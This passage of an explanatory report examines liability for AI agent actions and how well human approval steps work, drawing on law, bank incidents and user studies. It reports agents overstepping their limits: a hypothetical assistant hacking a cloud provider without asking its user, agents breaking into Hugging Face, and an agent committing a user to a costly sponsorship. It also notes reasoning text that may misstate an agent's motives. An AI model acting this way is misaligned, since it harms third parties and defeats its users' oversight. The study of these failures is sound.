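Suppose the clerk changes two of the 400 proposals on a typical day, or 0.5%, and that overturning a refusal takes a written explanation to a manager, while agreeing takes one click. The clerk can reject the agent's advice, but the company has made that harder than accepting it. On these facts, a regulator would probably conclude that the agent makes the decisions and the clerk's approval is a formality. The company would then need one of the exceptions in article 22, and it would owe refused customers an explanation and a way to appeal.

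It could also give the clerk a real role in the decisions without hiring anyone. If the agent proposes refusing 20 of the 400 customers, the clerk could spend 30 seconds on each of the 380 acceptances, a little over three hours in all. That would leave more than 14 minutes for each refusal, enough time to read the file and telephone the customer. A strict regulator could still regard the quick acceptances as automated, but customers who received their monitors are unlikely to complain.

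If the company buys the agent's scores from a provider and the clerk nearly always follows them, the provider is in the same legal position as SCHUFA.

### When the software is usually right

A company might object that all this penalizes it for using accurate software. If the agent is right about 99% of 400 daily orders, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 396 times and overturn four. A clerk who overturned four orders at random would have the same rate of disagreement, so the rate doesn't show how well a clerk reviews. A company worried about the rate might also tell its clerk to reject some sound proposals for show. More disagreement could even make decisions less fair, since reviewers have their own prejudices, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens acknowledges.

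The objection is correct about the rate taken alone. The Dutch regulator seems to accept this, because it treats how often assessors reject an algorithm's output as a reason to investigate further, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. It also suggests planting errors to see whether assessors catch them. If two clerks each overturn four real orders a day, but one catches nearly every planted error and the other misses them, only the first is reviewing properly.

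The FDA exemption avoids the problem because it depends on whether doctors could have checked the program's recommendations, not on how often they disagree with them. A program can be exempt even if doctors follow it every time. Accurate software does not qualify if it cannot show the reasons for its recommendations in a form a doctor can assess, which is true of many machine-learning systems. Those products can still reach the market, but as regulated devices.

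Article 22 does not forbid accurate systems, because a company can admit that its software decides and rely on one of the exceptions. It must then offer people safeguards, mainly an explanation and access to a human, which help the four customers a day whom a 99% accurate system gets wrong. But the exceptions are narrow. A lender may struggle to show that automation is "necessary" for a contract when its competitors use loan officers. The Commission's wording would ease this problem, and the UK has largely removed it.

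The objection is strongest when made on behalf of a supplier of scores, such as the credit agency SCHUFA. The more accurate its scores become, the more closely banks will follow them, and the more likely producing a score is to count as a prohibited decision. SCHUFA cannot require banks to consider its scores more carefully. The CJEU answers that only the agency can tell a refused borrower how it arrived at the score, which is a good reason to require the agency to explain the score but a weaker reason to prohibit it.

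## Who is liable when a person approved the action, or should have been asked?

A clerk who approves a harmful action rarely has to pay for the harm, because an employer is normally liable to outsiders for its employees' carelessness at work, and outsiders would rather sue a company than a clerk. The approval matters more afterwards, when the deployer and the provider each argue that the other should have prevented the harm.

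Unlike the supplier of the monitors, some people harmed by an agent, for example through a leak of their data, have no contract with its user or provider. They usually have to prove negligence, show that a product was defective, or find a statute that helps them.

### What each party controls

English and American courts are reluctant to compensate a purely financial loss, meaning one that does not follow from an injury or damaged property, even when it was a foreseeable result of someone's carelessness.

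IMDA's working group generally thought that a party falls short if it takes too few precautions with what it controls. The person at an approval step controls only the answer, and usually cannot choose how many requests they get or what the screen shows. They should read the screen, reject anything outside their instructions, and ask if something is unclear.

The deployer chooses the agent's job and permissions, who reviews its actions, and how long they have to do so. A misplaced allow rule is the deployer's mistake, and so is giving one clerk more requests than anyone could read, because a company does not take reasonable care merely by employing someone to approve requests. The Singapore group accepted that meaningful human review becomes harder to sustain as agents get faster, and suggested monitoring routine tasks and reserving human authorisation for significant ones.

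The provider decides whether the product has an approval feature, what it does by default, and how thoroughly to test whether the agent uses it. The provider's responsibility may be divided between the company that trained the model and the one that built an agent from it. Some of the group thought model developers should deal only with general risks, since they cannot anticipate every use. Others thought developers should do more because they have the most control over how the model behaves.

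### The assistant that didn't ask

The group tested these ideas on a hypothetical case. Company Y sells a personal assistant that can operate a computer, and its terms make users responsible for whatever the assistant does. A user, Alice, gives it access to a document that is stored with a cloud provider, Z, and contains her contact and credit card details. With each task, she tells it to ask before taking high-impact steps.

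One night Alice asks the assistant to book a popular class that opens at midnight. Z is down for maintenance, so the assistant cannot open the document. It breaks into Z's servers without asking her. Z suffers more downtime and loses money. Other customers' documents become public, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves.

The group agreed that carelessness by the parties could foreseeably harm Z and its customers, but doubted that every party owed a duty of care. Singapore law also requires proximity, a sufficiently close relationship between the parties. Y has no dealings with Z's customers, and a duty to them might amount to a duty to everyone. But Y sells its assistant for use at scale, and people expect software companies to keep fixing their products. Some members thought that more control should itself make a party more proximate to the victims.

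If there was a duty, the group's view of reasonable care was roughly this:

| | What they controlled | What care might have required |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and built-in safeguards | Training the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts; disclosing how reliably it asks for confirmation |
| Tool provider | The software that clicks and types in the browser | Perhaps blocking sites known to be harmful; the tool itself worked correctly |
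| Company Y | The assistant's design, tests and approval features | Testing whether it obeys instructions; adding safeguards if it doesn't; warning users |
| Alice | Her instructions, and how closely she watched | Telling it to ask first, as she did; perhaps monitoring it |
| Z | Its own security | Industry-standard protection, which it had |

The group suggested judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user". It is hard to see what more such a user should have done. She could have stayed up to watch, but then she would have gained little by using an agent. Her instruction was only text in a prompt, so it worked only if the model followed it. Y, however, could have put an approval step in ordinary software outside the model.

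#### Reasoning text as evidence

Before the break-in, the assistant wrote out its reasoning. It described the break-in as a high-impact action that would normally require consulting Alice, then noted that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

If that account is accurate, it helps Alice, because a better-worded instruction would have made no difference. But IMDA's group doubted that courts could rely on it. A model generates its reasoning text the same way as its other output, and the text may omit or misstate what produced the action. Examining the model's internal workings might be more reliable, but would make the case more expensive to prove.

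The text could still help show that Y was careless, whatever caused the break-in. It contained a warning beforehand that a high-impact action was coming, and Y could have had software check for such warnings. That makes carelessness easier to argue even if nobody can explain why the model ignored Alice.

Causation would be hard to establish anyway, because the training, Y's design and Alice's prompt all contributed. Some members thought it might be impossible to find out what went wrong inside a trained model. Others replied that courts often divide blame on imperfect evidence.

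#### Was a break-in foreseeable?

Courts ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable and generally ignore exactly how it happened. The group's example is a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. Its deployer might never have imagined theft but could easily have foreseen financial loss, since any trading agent can trade badly.

The outcome depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. A leak of personal data is foreseeable when an assistant handles personal documents. A break-in at a cloud provider was arguably an "abnormal and disproportionate escalation" from booking a class. Some members answered that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, but the group thought this argument too vague unless tied to a particular type of harm.

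The paper came out two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A provider would now have a harder time arguing that a break-in was unimaginable, at least if its assistant used a similarly capable model.

### Should someone pay without being at fault?

Every party in Alice's case might have taken reasonable care, which would leave Z and its customers without compensation. The group therefore considered strict liability. Victims could claim from any of a defined set of companies, such as the model developer, Y and any business deployer, and those companies would divide the cost. Alternatively, the law could require one of them to pay first and let it recover the rest from the others.

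The members disagreed about strict liability. Supporters wanted to spare victims a long technical dispute and give companies a reason to limit what their agents can do. Opponents thought the liability could be open-ended, because harm from an agent can spread much further than harm from a faulty toaster. They also objected that strict liability would make users less careful and would treat companies that invest in testing the same as those that don't.

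Strict liability would still give a company a reason to test its agent, because good testing should reduce accidents and so what the company pays, even if it has no defence when one happens. The worry about open-ended liability is more serious than the objection about testing. The group discussed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, capping the amount, or covering only victims within one or two steps of the agent. Z would be one step from Alice's assistant, and Z's customers might be two.

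### A duty to build confirmation steps

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) keeps negligence but makes the developer's duty more specific. Under its proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard, an agent must describe any high-risk action and get a person's confirmation before taking it. High-risk actions are those that are irreversible, affect third parties, involve significant money or have legal consequences. The developer must also show users how certain the agent's advice is, check during long tasks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that reveal tampering.

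One of Yao's cases comes from a *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, and ended up spending nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, because Heyneman chose the goal and the agent chose the means. People who hire contractors are generally not liable for the contractor's methods, so Yao would look to the developer or deployer that let the agent make such a commitment without a spending cap or a confirmation step.

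Yao compares an agent that instead pursues a goal unconnected to the user's to an employee who has abandoned the job for a "frolic". The user is then not liable, and the developer faces strict liability for a defective design. Alice's assistant broke in to get the details it needed for her booking, so it was still pursuing her goal and the contractor comparison applies. Her instruction to ask first was not a confirmation step in Yao's sense because the software didn't enforce it, so Y would probably fail the standard.

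The comparison with contractors gives a stronger reason why Alice should not pay than why Y, the developer, should. A victim can sue a human contractor but not software, so Yao needs another reason to hold the developer liable. The best one is that the developer could have built the confirmation step.

A confirmation step would also have to detect the break-in before it happened, and a break-in can consist of many requests that each look ordinary. Yao asks only for proportionate checks at foreseeable high-risk moments. That is reasonable, but courts would still have to decide what was foreseeable.

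The list of high-risk actions is also very broad. It includes actions that affect a third party, and almost every email does. A developer that asked users to confirm every such action would meet the standard but teach them to click without reading. Yao accepts that users may get used to confirmation requests, and that nobody has yet tested the standard against court decisions or how people rely on agents.

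The requirement would appeal to courts because checking whether a feature exists is easier than judging a model's output. But a useless confirmation screen could satisfy it. In variant (c), where the clerk approves 1,000 monitors without noticing, the developer can point to an approval step. A court would have to read the requirement to "describe" the action strictly, so that a screen without the quantity or the total price fails.

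Users can also waive protection by choosing an autonomous mode. Yao thinks an informed and specific choice may increase the user's share of the fault but does not excuse the developer for every legally significant act that follows. In variant (d), where the order bypassed the clerk, the company made no such choice because it did not know that its allow rule had disabled the approval step.

### Can a missing approval step be a product defect?

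According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the EU's new Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability only for damage to natural persons, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a developer of AI systems counts as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024).

Under article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning after its release.

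A missing approval step could meet that test. Suppose a home assistant tidies up a family's cloud storage and permanently deletes ten years of photographs without asking. The Directive covers the destruction of data that people do not use professionally. The family could argue that anyone would expect to be asked before an irreversible deletion, especially if a prompt would have cost the provider little and competing products have one. If the family had switched off a clear warning the week before, the provider would have a much stronger case.

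The Directive would do little for the victims in the other examples. It compensates only natural persons, which excludes the company with 1,000 monitors, Z, and a business whose production database is deleted by a coding agent. Z's customers had their data leaked and lost money, but the Directive's recitals exclude privacy infringements and purely economic loss unless they accompany a type of damage it covers.

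#### When someone else clicked

Under the Directive, if a defect and a third party's act or omission both caused the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same. Suppose a defect causes a hospital's software agent to propose ten times the right dose of a drug, a nurse approves it, and the patient is injured. The patient can claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which may then seek a contribution from the hospital under national law.

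A court can reduce the claim if the injured person was also at fault, so the patient's approval could matter. The manufacturer cannot exclude its liability to the patient by contract, so a term like Y's, which makes the user responsible for everything, would not exclude that liability.

The patient must still prove the defect, the injury and the causal link, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Rules on human oversight could therefore help decide liability, but the main ones do not apply yet.

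### Oversight duties under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article does not require a person to approve every action, but at least two people must confirm certain biometric identifications.

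Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to follow the provider's instructions. A deployer that lets reviewers reject actions but punishes them for doing so would have trouble showing that they have authority.

Both articles belong to the postponed high-risk rules, which Cuatrecasas identifies as chapter III, sections 1 to 3. According to Data Protection Report (2026), a law firm blog, these rules apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems embedded in regulated products. For at least the first year of the new Directive, a claimant will therefore have little chance of using a breach of article 14 to establish a defect.

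Neither article will protect the purchasing clerk, whose work is not a high-risk use. Credit scoring is a high-risk use, so from December 2027 the employer of the clerk in Madrid who reviews credit applications will have to provide enough support for real oversight. The Act does not give customers a right to compensation, but a breach of it could help them prove carelessness under national law.

### "The AI did it" in California

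California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from using the defence that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's harm. The section covers model developers, companies that build agents, deployers and, on its wording, users like Alice.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) found no case in which such a defence had succeeded. It cited Air Canada's argument about its chatbot as an example of a failed attempt. Business groups objected that an early version of the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained available, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025).

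The final text of AB 316 lets a defendant present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Baker Botts, a law firm, describes the ban as "narrow but targeted". In a Californian version of Alice's case, Y could not argue that it escapes liability because the assistant acted on its own, but it could use much the same facts to argue that nobody could have foreseen a break-in. The plaintiffs would still have to prove every part of their claim, so a claim that failed on duty of care would still fail under AB 316.

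AB 316 also does not stop a provider from blaming the person who approved the action. A provider can no longer defend itself by saying that the agent acted autonomously, but if the user clicked through a confirmation screen, it can still point to that click. This gives providers a reason to add approval steps, though not necessarily good ones.

### California v OpenAI

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, concerns the company's own conduct rather than an employee's mistaken approval. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, deliberately left out or removed protections during experiments, and broke its own internal policies.

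The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights shared by a community, rather than for negligence. It therefore does not need to show that OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care, a point on which Z's claim might fail. But it must persuade a court that the way a company tests software can be a public nuisance, which would stretch the concept beyond older cases about polluted rivers and blocked roads.

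The unfair competition claim is partly about OpenAI's public statements. According to the complaint, the company said it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it had admitted to investigators. If the state proves that those statements were misleading, it could win on that point without settling how much monitoring reasonable care requires. A provider that advertises its agent as "always under human control" takes a similar risk if the approval step is easy to bypass.

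California wants court orders requiring changes, penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, restitution, and any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it has strengthened its safeguards since July and published technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet ruled. If it orders specific safeguards, lawyers in negligence cases will probably cite them as evidence of what a careful developer does.

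### Does a click move the responsibility?

Company Y's terms leave users responsible for everything the assistant does, and Wells Fargo has told its customers much the same about their payment agents. This is defensible when a person has approved the specific action. They knew what they wanted, they had a chance to stop the action, and nobody else could check the order against their wishes as easily. If approval had no effect on liability, people would have less reason to read what they approve.

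The best-known objection comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. Much of the later discussion focused on the pilots' errors.

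A death in Arizona in 2018 supports both views. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who could have prevented the death by watching the road, was looking away. American accident investigators blamed Vasquez's inattention. They also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers weakly and for failing to deal with the complacency that predictably sets in when people monitor automation. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

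Terms like Y's cannot stop Z from suing Y, because Z never accepted them, but they might affect who ultimately pays. In Britain and Singapore, the Unfair Contract Terms Act also requires many disclaimers of liability for negligence to be reasonable.

#### The clerk and the 1,000 monitors

In variant (c), the approval matters little to the supplier, which has a contract with the company either way. The company would like to recover its loss from the clerk or the provider.

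In England, the House of Lords decided in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957) that an employer that has paid damages for an employee's carelessness can recover the money from that employee. Insurers later agreed not to bring such claims except in cases like deliberate misconduct, and few clerks could pay £180,000. The clerk is more likely to lose their job, and would still bear a large share of the blame despite not having built the agent.

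A negligence claim against the provider would be difficult because the loss is purely financial, so the company would mostly depend on its contract. If the contract promises an agent that follows instructions, the company can argue that the provider broke that promise when the agent ordered ten times too many monitors. The provider will answer that the clerk saw the order and approved it.

How good that answer is depends on what the clerk saw. Suppose the screen read "1,000 monitors, £200,000, budget £20,000" and the clerk had ten orders to review that day. The clerk could easily have stopped the order, and it is fair to hold the company responsible for the approval. Now suppose the screen showed the raw tool call, with the quantity in the middle of a block of code, and this was the clerk's three hundredth request that day. People in that position miss things, and the company should have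 known it, so blaming the clerk would be a clear case of Elish's crumple zone.

But the provider is not automatically responsible in the second case. If its kit passed the company all the details of the order and the company built the unreadable screen, the company is mostly at fault. If the provider supplied the screen, the company has a much better reply to the argument that its clerk approved the order. The log will show the same human approval in every version, so anyone defending the clerk will need a copy of the screen.

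## How well do human approval steps work?

An approval step protects a company only if the reviewer notices bad proposals and the software then does what the reviewer decided. A clerk may approve an order for 1,000 monitors without noticing the number, or may reject the order and still receive the monitors because the "reject" button didn't work.

Banks relied on human approval long before AI agents existed, and two of their mistakes are documented in detail in public records. No AI was involved in either case, but the staff were trained and had more reason than most people to read the screen.

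### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order system let traders enter either the value of the shares or a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units, which created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains why the trader's own check failed. The trader looked at one field to confirm the size of the order. That field normally showed the number of units times the index price. But the price feed was down and the software used minus one as the price, so the field showed minus 58 million, which looked right to someone who expected 58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

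A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible unless the trader scrolled down. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader could override all of them except 65 hard blocks. One of the warnings that could be overridden, known as soft blocks, applied to any set of orders worth more than $100 million in total. It could have been the most useful warning, but because of the missing price data, it showed only that the software could not find the total. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the whole list.

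The hard blocks removed $248 billion of orders. A final confirmation box showed the value of the rest, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". A second system blocked another $7 billion, and the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that would sell the shares gradually over the day. Eleven minutes later the trader noticed strange figures in a different program, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

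The software also sent 284 alerts about large orders to a monitoring desk, which was covering for absent colleagues and did not pass the alerts on. Another team emailed that desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

The trader clicked past a total more than 3,000 times too large, but the regulators held the firm responsible and fined it about £61.6 million between them. The FCA treated the pop-up itself as a breach of the firm's duties, partly because traders could override many warnings without reading them. It also pointed out that Citigroup's New York desk had operated under a hard limit on the total value of a set of orders since 2013, and that a similar limit would have stopped the whole $444 billion. The PRA considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls.

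These duties apply to financial firms, not to a company buying monitors. But a judge deciding whether that company took reasonable care could easily apply the same reasoning.

### Three people approve $894 million

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, but it also sent them about $894 million of its own money.

*In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, the trial court's decision, explains how the mistake happened. The easiest way to make this interest payment in the bank's software was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and to send the principal (the amount still owed, without interest) to an internal "wash account" so that it never left the bank. To do that, staff had to fill in three boxes, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal", but the employee who entered the payment filled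 in only "principal".

The bank had a "six-eye" rule, under which one person entered a payment, a second checked it and a third gave final approval. All three believed that the "principal" box was enough. The senior manager who gave final approval wrote, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash." When the second employee released the payment, a warning said that "funds will be sent out of the bank" but did not give an amount. The employee expected the interest to leave the bank, so the warning seemed correct and they clicked "YES".

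Extra reviewers help most when they make different mistakes. If three people each miss one bad payment in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one in a thousand. Citibank's reviewers shared a false belief about the software, so the second and third added very little. The confirmation screens listed $894 million as paid, but the employee who looked at them assumed the money had gone to the internal account. A company has a similar problem if its clerk and manager both rely on an agent's own summary of an order.

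Citibank discovered the error the next morning and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned about $385 million, but others kept about $500 million. In February 2021, Judge Jesse Furman ruled that they could keep it. Under New York law, a creditor can keep a mistaken payment of money it is owed if the creditor did nothing misleading to get the payment and had no notice of the mistake. The payments matched the debt to the penny, and Furman thought it would have been "borderline irrational" to suspect such a sophisticated bank of an error that size.

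The Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) overturned that judgment. The appeals court held that the lenders did have notice of the mistake, and that they were not yet entitled to the money because the loan was not due for another three years. Revlon was close to collapse, and investors were trading its debt for 20% to 30% of its face value. An employee at one of the investment managers had asked colleagues whether the payment could be a mistake, but none of the managers called Citibank or Revlon to check. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) reports that a lawyer who worked on a brief in the appeal counted five publicly reported mistaken transfers since 2014, each of hundreds of millions of dollars.

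Neither court thought that three approvals made the payment intentional. A company whose clerk approved the wrong order can therefore still argue that it made a mistake. But Furman's reasoning suggests that a company known for careful checks may find it harder to show that the other side should have suspected a mistake.

### How often do reviewers catch a bad proposal?

Nobody can calculate an error rate from two disasters, because the mistakes that bank staff caught did not reach court. Experiments are better for this because researchers know which proposals are bad.

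The largest recent test is described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the study, 1,053 paid testers did coding work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Code would use the automatic check by default for many customers instead of asking them to approve each action.

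Anthropic had a stake in this result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, which might explain why they caught so few. The decline during a session fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

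In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure means little by itself, because most requests are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they are willing to disagree with it, though a plan may leave more room for disagreement than a command that runs some tests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

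Many users turn approval requests off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave them too little information. For example, a user asked to approve "python3 setup.py" can't tell from the command what the script will do to their files.

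#### Everyday tasks

People without software backgrounds may do better with requests in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 had to approve or reject every action, and they approved 40% of those that exceeded the request. Most let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while about a third let it read private messages.

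Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This group let through more of the actions that went too far, and 133 of the 148 got through because someone clicked "allow" when asked. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because a person might be glad of a phone call they never requested. Participants in every group reported feeling in control.

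The request can also look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file called "report.csv" and asks to send it to the auditor. The user allowed both the tool and the recipient, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

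In one experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. People who saw a conventional approval request approved 55% of the unsafe ones. People who saw the user's original instruction, the relevant history and the combined effect of the action approved 24%, but they took twice as long, about 33 seconds per request, and approved slightly fewer of the safe ones. People who saw the same facts in a plain chronological log approved 33% of the unsafe requests. Each version had only 20 participants, and the difference between 24% and 33% could be due to chance.

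#### Following advice and ignoring it

Researchers call accepting incorrect AI advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026). A reviewer can do both. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), richer screens did not help people tell good advice from bad. The AI's advice was right 75% of the time. With one version of the screen, people overrode 44% of the wrong advice but also 32% of the right advice. With another, they overrode 35% of the wrong advice and 23% of the right advice. That works out to about 62% and 67% correct decisions, compared with 75% if they had always followed the advice.

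AI advice can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about obscure details in films. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. In another, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% while average confidence rose from 30 to 76. Small payments for right answers and penalties for wrong ones improved accuracy, but most people still answered when they should have declined.

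Film trivia is very different from purchasing, and few companies would keep an agent that was almost always wrong. But a good clerk sometimes has to say that they can't tell whether an order is right, and a fluent draft may make them less likely to say so.

People do not follow AI advice in every setting. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people made choices about pension investments, and those who started far from the AI's recommendation generally ended far from it. They seem to have had their own choice in mind before seeing the advice, whereas a clerk who approves an agent's action starts with the agent's draft.

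The share of bad proposals may partly explain why the results vary so much:

| Study | How many proposals were bad | How many of those people caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 14% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 25% | 35% to 44%, depending on the screen |
| Yan | 39% | 60% in the group that reviewed every action |
| Hossain and colleagues | 50% | 45% to 76%, depending on the screen |

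These studies differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it makes sense that people look harder when they keep finding problems. A clerk whose agent places one bad order a month is probably more like Anthropic's testers than like someone who finds a problem in every second request.

### Does the software carry out the decision?

Even a perfect reviewer depends on software to carry out the decision. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two obligations: rejected work must stop, and approved work must finish if it is still possible and any conditions on the approval still hold. An agent that refused to do anything would always meet the first obligation but never the second.

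In the first test, three language models each handled 100 retail cases, such as cancelling orders. Every case ran once with an approval and once with a rejection. The models carried out none of the 300 rejected actions and left seven of the 300 approved ones unfinished. In one case, the customer had approved two cancellations, but the model made the first and then asked again about the second. Not all seven were clear errors. One model had found a price difference and asked the customer to confirm it, as a careful employee would.

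The frameworks that pause an agent and restart it after an approval did worse. In tests of one called CrewAI, 336 of 672 approved actions never happened. CrewAI had saved the approvals, but after a pause in certain branching workflows it did not put the approved step back in the queue. It correctly stopped all 672 rejected actions. After the researchers repaired the code, all 672 approved actions went through. Google's Agent Development Kit had a similar but smaller fault. When someone approved two cancellations and both approvals came back in one reply, the software carried out only one cancellation.

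A third framework, Agno, acted on approvals that no longer applied. The user had approved a bank transfer on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then left too little money to meet that condition, but the transfer still went ahead in all four runs with each model. This is much like variant (e), where the price of the monitors changes after the clerk approves the order. In a related test, the user withdrew approval for one transfer and approved another, but the software carried out the first before it processed the new instruction.

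The researchers also tested public workflows built with n8n, a tool that connects different apps. In four of the 59 workflows they could compare, the action that needed approval happened even after someone chose "Reject". One sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post, all without checking which answer the reviewer had given. The fourth followed its path for rejections but then set the item's status to "Approved". All four had a visible approval step, so an auditor who checked only that the step existed would have passed them.

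### How common are these faults?

Deng and colleagues chose situations where approvals were likely to go wrong, so their numbers do not measure how often that happens in real companies. The 672 CrewAI runs repeated 42 proposals under different conditions, and one set of repairs fixed every failure. The runs revealed a serious bug in one version of the software, but they do not establish that CrewAI loses half of all approvals.

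The n8n sample is closer to ordinary use because other people built the workflows. But the researchers started with 5,606 public workflows, picked 100 whose approval paths they could interpret, and dropped 41 they could not fully run or compare. Companies may correct a public workflow before they use it, and their private ones could be better or worse. If the remaining 59 had been a random sample, four failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3% to 16%.

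The perfect score on rejections is based on 100 cases per model, so a model could still ignore up to 3.7% of rejections. The score also covers only the models, so it doesn't reflect failures like those in the n8n workflows that ignored a rejection without any model making a mistake.

A company that uses the same framework in the same kind of workflow has good reason to expect the same fault. The researchers ran everything on copies of databases or with intercepted services, so no transfers or messages reached a real person.

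### What is an approval record worth?

Suppose 1% of the purchasing agent's orders are wrong, and the clerk approves all the correct ones. If the clerk catches 13.6% of the wrong orders, as Anthropic's testers did, an approved order still has a 0.87% chance of being wrong, compared with 1% without the clerk. A clerk who catches 60% reduces the chance to 0.4%, which could be worth a lot if each mistake costs £180,000.

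An approval log looks the same whether a clerk checks each payment order or approves it unread. The log may settle whether a payment was authorised, but it is weak evidence that the company took reasonable care. A court would also want to know the clerk's workload, what the approval screen showed, and whether the clerk had ever caught a bad order.

The company could fairly reply that a test using coding commands is weak evidence about a clerk who reads ten orders a day, and this is a good argument if the company has its own figures. But regulators have now fined a bank over its pop-up warnings, and an AI company has published figures on how rarely its testers caught a dangerous command. A company whose clerk sees 300 requests a day will therefore find it harder to claim that nobody could have expected mistakes.

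If the clerk rejected the order for 1,000 monitors but the software sent it anyway, the supplier still received an ordinary order and will probably be able to rely on it. The record of the rejection would be more useful in a claim against whoever built the faulty workflow.

An approval that the software loses can be just as expensive. Suppose the order has gone out by mistake, and the clerk approves a message revoking it. If the framework never sends that message, the supplier can still accept the order. The company will then have a contract for 1,000 monitors, even though its log shows that the clerk approved the revocation in time.

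## How should an approval step be designed?

The purchasing company has one clerk and an agent that can draft hundreds of orders a day. The company has to decide which orders the clerk sees, when the clerk sees them, and how much an approval allows the agent to do.

### Where the step belongs

An approval step should come just before the commit point, the last moment when a rejection can still stop the action. If the clerk approves a plan to buy monitors in the morning and the agent fills in the quantity in the afternoon, the clerk has approved the purchase without seeing how many monitors it covers.

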